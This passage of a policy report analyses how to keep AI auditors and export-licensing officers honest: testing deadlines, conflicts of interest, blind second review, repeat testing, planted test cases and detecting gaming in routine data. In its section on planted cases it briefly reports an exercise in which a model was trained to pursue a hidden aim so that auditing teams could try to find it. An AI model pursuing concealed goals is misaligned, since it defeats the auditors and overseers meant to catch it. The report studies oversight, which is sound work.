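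Workload can weaken audits even when nobody has a conflict of interest. Many companies close their books in December, so their auditors work very long hours early in the year. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies whose auditors had more of their work concentrated in this busy season. Persellin and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 700 auditors, who said they worked on average five hours a week beyond the point where quality starts to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the peak. These are the auditors' own estimates, and they have an interest in shorter hours, but their answers are consistent with the 2012 finding.

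### Short testing windows and fear of losing access

AI auditors have a busy season whenever a developer is about to launch a model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days for checks that had previously taken months. That month the non-profit METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple software tools. OpenAI denied that faster testing made its models less safe.

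A longer review period may still involve little work. In March 2026, METR described a three-week review of Anthropic's internal systems by one METR staff member, which is 120 hours at 40 hours a week. One person may find serious flaws in that time, but could not check all of a large company's security.

A contract could set a minimum number of working hours for the audit, counted only from when the developer supplies the version it intends to release. Without that minimum, a junior auditor who asks for another week is asking the client to delay a launch, and may learn not to ask. The audit report should also list any tests that the auditor had no time to run. Some work, such as reviewing the developer's testing methods, can start earlier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these reviews are most useful while the developer can still change its methods.

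Auditors also depend on developers for access to models. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations and other research. METR's staff have no fee to lose, but a developer could still withhold its models or the free tokens. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it did not yet have formal commitments from companies to give it access.

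Access has since improved, though developers still control part of what the public learns. In METR's 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public information about the companies' safety measures. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped negotiate the agreements. METR gave each company a private report, and the company could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Companies need some way to protect their secrets, but they can also use a right to withhold evidence to hide an embarrassing finding. An independent person could decide whether a disputed passage really contains a secret.

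The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside assessors, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A standard lets individual auditors cite a rule when they refuse bad terms, though a developer can still look for an auditor who doesn't follow it. A law that guarantees access for a fixed period would protect auditors better.

Licensing officers risk losing their posts. In early 2025, when senior staff were leaving the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one former official told Export Compliance Daily that people there were asking whether they would be fired. An officer who fears dismissal may approve a sale because superiors want it, even if no one orders it. BIS could let officers put objections in the file that managers can overrule in writing but cannot delete. It could also have someone outside the bureau review any dismissal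 or transfer that follows an objection. A leader could still wait a few months and remove the officer for another stated reason, so outside reviewers should look for patterns across many cases.

### Shares, former employers and the shortage of experts

If an AI auditor owned $1 million of shares in a developer and a harsh report lowered their value by 5%, the report would cost the auditor $50,000. An auditor who owns shares in a rival may instead gain from a harsh report. Apollo Research removes staff with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company, but its published rule doesn't mention shares in rivals.

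A blanket ban on staff with job or financial ties to AI developers would exclude many of the people who understand how developers train and protect their models, because they learned this by working there and were often paid partly in shares. If an audit firm had 12 qualified staff, four from each of three developers, a ban on former employees would leave nobody. Barring each person only from audits of their former employer would leave eight people for each developer's audit, but all eight would have ties to a rival.

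| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on anyone with ties | Removes the conflict | Excludes many of the experts |
| Disclosure | Costs little and keeps everyone available | The conflict remains |
| Recusal from one company's cases | Keeps the person available for other work | Can leave a case without an expert |
| Divestment | Ends the gain from a higher share price | Doesn't affect friendships or hopes of a job |
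| Narrow subcontracting | Uses an expert's knowledge without giving them a say in the verdict | Someone else must be able to check the answer |

The best choice depends partly on how easily the person can sell. Anyone can sell Nvidia shares within minutes, so BIS could require officers who handle chip cases to own none. Federal ethics rules have long let officials work on a case while holding up to $15,000 of shares in the listed companies it affects. A holding of that size is too small to matter much, since a 1% rise in the share price would earn the officer $150, but a complete ban would be easier to explain to the public. Officials who must sell can usually postpone the tax on their gains, which makes the rule fairer.

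Recusal would work less well at BIS. Two former senior officials told Export Compliance Daily that the bureau was already "one employee deep" in many technologies, so recusing that employee could leave nobody qualified to review the application. In AI auditing, recusal is often the only practical option because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Audit firms could require staff to sell their shares at the first opportunity and keep them off audits of that company until they do.

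Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where one audit organisation lacks the necessary expertise. The same arrangement can limit conflicts of interest. A former employee of a developer could explain how its training system works or help design a test, while people without ties to the company run the test and write the conclusions. The audit report should disclose the former employee's interest, and that person should not see the draft conclusions.

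Disclosure should accompany all these measures. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists possible conflicts of interest among the minimum that evaluators should disclose. METR says it will disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. But readers who learn that an auditor owns shares still can't tell whether the shares affected the findings. Most licence files are also confidential, so BIS officers need to disclose their interests to an ethics official with the power to reassign the case.

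### When flat pay works better than a bonus

A bonus is most useful when someone can easily repeat the work to check it, as engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. An AI audit firm could therefore offer a small bonus for accurate results on standard model tests.

Flat pay is better for staff who decide the hardest chip licences or judge a developer's whole approach to safety, because mistakes in this work can stay hidden and each person handles too few cases to separate skill from luck. A higher flat salary narrows the pay gap with industry without rewarding haste, and a payment for staying three years, which doesn't depend on what staff approve, could keep scarce specialists.

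Someone still needs to notice poor work by staff on flat pay. In a professional review, experienced colleagues read a sample of files and judge whether the reasoning was sound on the evidence available at the time. The sample should include approvals that nobody complained about. Reviewers can have favourites or share the office's blind spots, so at least one should come from outside it.

The reviewers also need time and a reason to be critical. At the Patent Office, a supervisor must approve the work of junior examiners, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Supervisors have their own cases and an incentive to maximise their unit's output, and examiners can submit work in large batches at the end of a reporting period. Examiners' bonuses are modest, typically no more than 10% of base pay. Flat salaries for licensing officers would therefore achieve little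 if BIS still judged their supervisors by the number of cases closed.

A professional body can give AI auditors a reason to refuse when a manager asks for a softer report, because they could lose the right to practise. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends associations that publish ethical standards, check applicants, investigate complaints and remove members. The threat of removal would be weak until regulators or clients require auditors to be members. In a field this small, the people judging a complaint would also often know the person accused.

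## Checking decisions after the fact and detecting gaming

Staff on flat pay still need their work checked, and the checker needs a fair way to choose and judge cases. An agency can have a second person decide some cases again without seeing the first decision, repeat an auditor's tests, submit fake cases, visit the places where exported goods should be, or compare staff who do similar work. No agency appears to have published results from blind reviews or fake applications in chip licensing, so the argument for those two methods rests on reasoning and on experience elsewhere.

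### Blind second review of a random sample

In a blind second review, another officer decides the same application without knowing what the first one decided. The agency picks the files at random from approvals, refusals and applications returned without action. Someone removes the first officer's name, recommendation and summary, along with any later news, such as the buyer's appearance on a blacklist. The second officer traces the buyer's owners again, because a file can look clean when nobody has traced them. If the two decisions differ, a third person reads both sets of reasons without knowing whose they are, and records whether the first officer missed a fact or weighed the same facts differently.

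A second review takes about as long as a careful first one. Rechecking 5% of BIS's 30,500 applications would mean about 1,500 files a year. At 11 hours a file, the average in the earlier invented case mix, that would take about 13 full-time officers.

Careful officers sometimes disagree, so a disagreement with the reviewer doesn't prove that an officer was careless. The agency can measure ordinary disagreement by giving some files to two reviewers. If two careful officers disagree on 10% of files, an officer who disagrees with the reviewer on 12% is probably as careful as anyone else. The officer and the reviewer can also agree on a wrong decision, because a good forgery can fool both of them and people trained in the same office tend to trust the same documents.

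Reviewers from another department can help because they are less likely to share those habits. For example, Defense officials said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences. GAO found that Defense learned of the removals only because its staff looked up old licences as precedents for new applications. BIS considered the removals correct under its own 2014 memorandum on standard conditions, so a reviewer inside BIS might have approved them.

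But Defense found the removals by accident, so there may be others. Seven cases can't show how common the practice was. A second agency can also be mistaken. BIS says that the conditions it removed from five of the licences were redundant or irrelevant, and that it did impose conditions on the other two. This evidence doesn't establish whether any of the exports became more dangerous.

BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disputes to the other departments for discussion. GAO pointed out that the seven licences had already been through that process when BIS removed the conditions. A more reliable check would compare the text of every issued licence with the conditions the committee had agreed on. Software could do most of the comparison once both records were in one system.

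### Repeat testing by another auditor

A regulator can ask a second AI auditor to repeat some of the first one's tests. The back-checks in the Gujarat pollution experiment are a good model (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*). Staff rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically six days later, and the auditors knew this might happen. The staff came from institutions that audited a different class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

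The short gap mattered because a factory's emissions change. AI models change too, so the developer has to keep the exact version that the first auditor tested, along with the prompts, settings and scoring rules. The second auditor must also allow for chance. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, two honest teams that each make 20 attempts could easily record 8 and 12 successes.

Automated tests take little effort to repeat, which is one reason to follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to make audit procedures automated and reproducible wherever feasible. The larger burdens of repeating an audit are the developer's time and the risk of giving a second team access to secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Insurers have the clearest interest in strict assessments because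 they lose money when an audit misses something.

If a test measures the wrong thing, a second auditor that repeats it will get the same reassuring score, so the second auditor should design some tests of its own. Judgements about a company's safety culture are harder to repeat, because staff who have already been interviewed once may give more polished answers the second time.

### Planted test cases

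A planted test application has a known right answer, which real licence applications usually lack. Someone outside the licensing office invents an exporter and a buyer, hides a flaw such as an owner on the Entity List, and submits the application in the normal way. Only a few people know about the test, and they cancel any licence before anyone can use it.

In a test GAO reported in 2007, its investigators obtained a genuine licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the name of a company that existed only on paper. They withdrew a similar application to Maryland after an official there said the state would visit the company before granting a licence.

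In an AI audit, the developer has to help test the auditors, for example by giving them a model with a deliberate flaw. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed.

Planting a test case can take far more work than a second review, because a convincing front company needs an address, a website and registration papers. An agency could run only a few each year, so it would learn more about the office than about any one officer. Testers can also plant only the tricks they have thought of, and officers may learn to recognise the fakes. But if officers suspect that any dull file might be a test, they have a reason to read them all properly.

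### Visits to see where exported goods went

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits to foreign buyers *end-use checks*. They include pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. The latter establish whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as agreed. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, compared with 1,509 in 2023 and 1,033 in 2013 on GAO's figures.

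Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before shipment, or about one for every 560 licence applications. The other 1,786 came too late to prevent a diversion, though finding one might stop the same buyer's next order.

In China, BIS did not always finish the checks it had planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. American companies made 9.35 million exports there over the same period, so BIS selected about one in 14,600 for a check. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that needed no licence, so the rate for sensitive goods must have been higher.

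BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its tracking system for months or years. It had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the remaining 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list, so later orders from those parties might not have received extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the problem only from the audit. The tracking system cannot send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether anyone had acted on it.

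Visits also need trained people abroad. BIS officers posted to embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. BIS asked Congress for 18 more of these officers for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

Staff of the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration have also done some checks. Their main job is to help American companies sell abroad, so they have little reason to discover that those companies' customers are cheating. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the department that these staff might not understand how to conduct the checks or prevent conflicts of interest. In a report on firearms exports, GAO also recommended that Commerce deal with staff shortages and potentially conflicting duties in this work.

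Even a careful visit shows only where the chips are that day. The buyer can move them later or let a forbidden customer use them remotely. If the buyer refuses to cooperate or the officer can't find the goods, BIS rates the check "unverified". That rating may reflect diversion or only poor record-keeping.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the think tank IAPS suggests using signal delays as a first check on a chip's location. A computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Officials would ask for video or send an inspector only if something looked wrong. The method can't show who is using a chip, and it can't locate chips that are switched off in a warehouse.

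### Random visits and targeted visits

BIS specialists choose most visits by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, buyers and destinations. This is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it can't be used to estimate how common diversion is. Suppose chips turn out to be missing in 10 of 100 targeted visits. The rate among all shipments might be 0.1% if the specialists are good at picking out diverted shipments, or 10% if they do no better than chance.

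The State Department's checks on arms exports have the same limitation, because officials choose which exports to check based on risk. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, but that share can't be applied to American arms exports as a whole. If the share falls next year, buyers may have become more honest, or officials may have chosen the wrong cases.

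Choosing every visit at random would show the true rate of offending, but would probably catch fewer offenders. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat normally decided which factories to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's regulator to add visits at a randomly chosen group of factories, which doubled their inspection rate from about two a year to four.

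The factories in this group complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often than the others. In an early analysis in 2013, the researchers thought the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps from a penalty. By 2018 they put more weight on poor targeting, since the random visits had found fewer extreme violators than the visits that inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times a year.

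Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This was a simulation based on the experiment, so the exact ratio depends on the model's assumptions. They found that the regulator had this advantage despite knowing little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

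BIS may gain less from targeting than the pollution regulator did, because a smuggler can set up a new company for each order, while a factory stays in one place and inspectors can learn how it operates. BIS could keep most visits targeted and reserve a tenth, or about 180 visits in fiscal 2025, for licensed chip shipments drawn at random. If inspectors had found the chips in place on all 180 visits, BIS could have been 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such shipments had gone missing by the time of a visit.

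### Comparison of staff who receive similar cases

If an agency assigns similar applications at random, each officer should get about the same mix of good and bad ones, so any large difference between their approval rates probably comes from the officers. Researchers could detect patent examiners' favours to future employers partly because the Patent Office assigns applications almost at random. Comparing approval rates takes little beyond an analyst's time, because the agency already has the records. But random assignment limits managers' freedom to send each case to the officer who knows most about it.

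Luck also produces differences in approval rates. If two equally strict officers each decide 100 similar cases and tend to approve about 85% of them, there is roughly a 1 in 20 chance that their rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more. An office of 30 officers has 435 pairs, so about 20 pairs would differ that much even if all the officers were equally strict.

The comparison shows who is lenient relative to colleagues, but it can't show whose decisions are right or detect a bad habit that everyone shares. It also doesn't work for the largest chip orders, because BIS's approvals for China came from only 21 applications.

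### How many decisions to recheck

Suppose an agency rechecks a random share *p* of decisions, and an employee has made *n* bad ones. If a recheck always spots the error, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an officer makes 20 bad approvals and 5% of decisions are rechecked, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An AI auditor might write only a few reports a year. If two are false, the chance of finding at least one at the same recheck rate is just under 10%. The last column of the table assumes that a recheck spots only 60% of errors.

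| Employee | Share rechecked | Chance of finding an error if rechecks are perfect | Chance if rechecks spot 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with 20 bad approvals | 5% | 64% | 46% |
| Auditor with 2 false reports | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Auditor with 2 false reports | 50% | 75% | 51% |
| Auditor with 2 false reports | 100% | 100% | 84% |

A regulator that oversees audits of only a handful of developers therefore has to recheck nearly all of them, though it doesn't have to redo each one in full. An audit may contain dozens of separate tests, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of them. If ten of the results are false, the team has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the team would miss it four times out of five, so it should always repeat the tests on which the launch decision depends.

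The 64% also overstates how well the 5% rate works for licensing officers. An officer who decides 119 cases a year and wrongly approves 2% of them would take more than eight years to make 20 bad approvals. In any one year, reviewers would check about six of the officer's files and probably find nothing wrong.

The same sample measures the whole office's error rate much more precisely. If 2% of all decisions were bad, 1,500 rechecks would find about 30 bad ones, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.3% and 2.7%. BIS could repeat the rechecks each year to see whether a new deadline or staff cut had made decisions worse. It could also recheck a larger share of risky cases, as long as it drew cases at random within each risk group and weighted the results accordingly.

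Accuracy bonuses need even more data than detection, because they have to rank people fairly. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third earned 35,000. Under the new system, a team with the maximum load of 15 factories, each visited three times a year, would have had about nine of its 45 visits rechecked, with readings for several pollutants from each.

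An AI auditor who writes three reports a year provides far less evidence. If careful reviewers disagree on 10% of reports, an honest auditor has a 27% chance that a reviewer will dispute at least one of the three. A bonus based on these reviews would depend largely on luck. Such a bonus could make more sense for standard model tests, where one audit produces many results that a second team can repeat.

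### Signs of gaming in routine data

Managers can also search ordinary records for signs of gaming. This costs much less than rechecking cases, but every sign could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions bunch just before a deadline | Officers rush doubtful cases | Hard cases take longer | Blind review of late and early decisions of similar difficulty |
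| Decisions surge at the end of a month or quarter | Staff hurry to meet a quota | More applications arrived a few weeks earlier | Compare the surge with filing dates |
| Returns without action rise | Officers restart the clock | A new rule confuses exporters, who file incomplete or unnecessary applications | Count how many exporters soon file again |
| Files get shorter | Officers skip checks | A new form removes repetition | See whether files still show who owns the buyer |
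| Approval rates differ between officers with random caseloads | An officer is careless or does favours | Luck, or an unnoticed difference in cases | Blind review of files from both officers |

Some odd patterns come from faults elsewhere in the system. For example, officials who recommend denial only to get more information will look unusually strict in the data.

Duflo and colleagues' 2013 report shows how to tell whether readings cluster just below a limit because auditors misreport them or because factories clean up just enough to comply. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors placed 73% of their readings for soot and dust between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. The independent back-checks put only 19% of readings in that range, so most of the clustering came from the auditors. A regulator could also use independent back-checks if an AI auditor's results kept landing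 just below a danger threshold.

### When the checks become a target

Any of these checks can distort the work once staff know it affects their careers. If reviewers sample only approvals, officers can stay out of trouble by refusing doubtful applications. If the agency rewards agreement with the second reviewer, officers have a reason to give the answer they expect from that reviewer, even when they have noticed something most reviewers would miss. They could also pad their files if they know that managers look for short ones.

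The number of end-use checks could become such a target. If Congress judged BIS by how many it completed, BIS could most easily raise the number by visiting cooperative buyers close to an embassy. BIS's internal deadlines create a less obvious risk that specialists will lean towards favourable results. A specialist has ten days to submit a favourable result, which needs no further action, but only five days to submit an unsatisfactory one, which can require a watch-list entry and an investigative lead.

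The inspector general has recommended that supervisors monitor these deadlines more closely, and BIS agreed. Closer monitoring should mean fewer forgotten cases, but it also gives an overworked specialist a reason to rate a doubtful visit as favourable. There is no evidence that anyone has done so. BIS could find out by asking a second specialist to rate a random sample of visit reports without seeing the first rating.

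Officers who fear the reviewers may also write notes mainly to protect themselves. If these notes added half an hour to each of BIS's 30,500 applications, they would take up the time of about 12 officers, nearly as many as the 5% blind review would need. Reviewers would also take longer to read the files and have more trouble finding the important facts.

BIS could limit this by requiring officers to record only who owns the buyer, how they found out, and why any warning sign did not change the decision. Reviewers could respond to an isolated disagreement with training, and managers could punish officers only for repeated carelessness or for recording checks they never did. Officers may not trust this policy until they see a colleague keep their job after an honest mistake.
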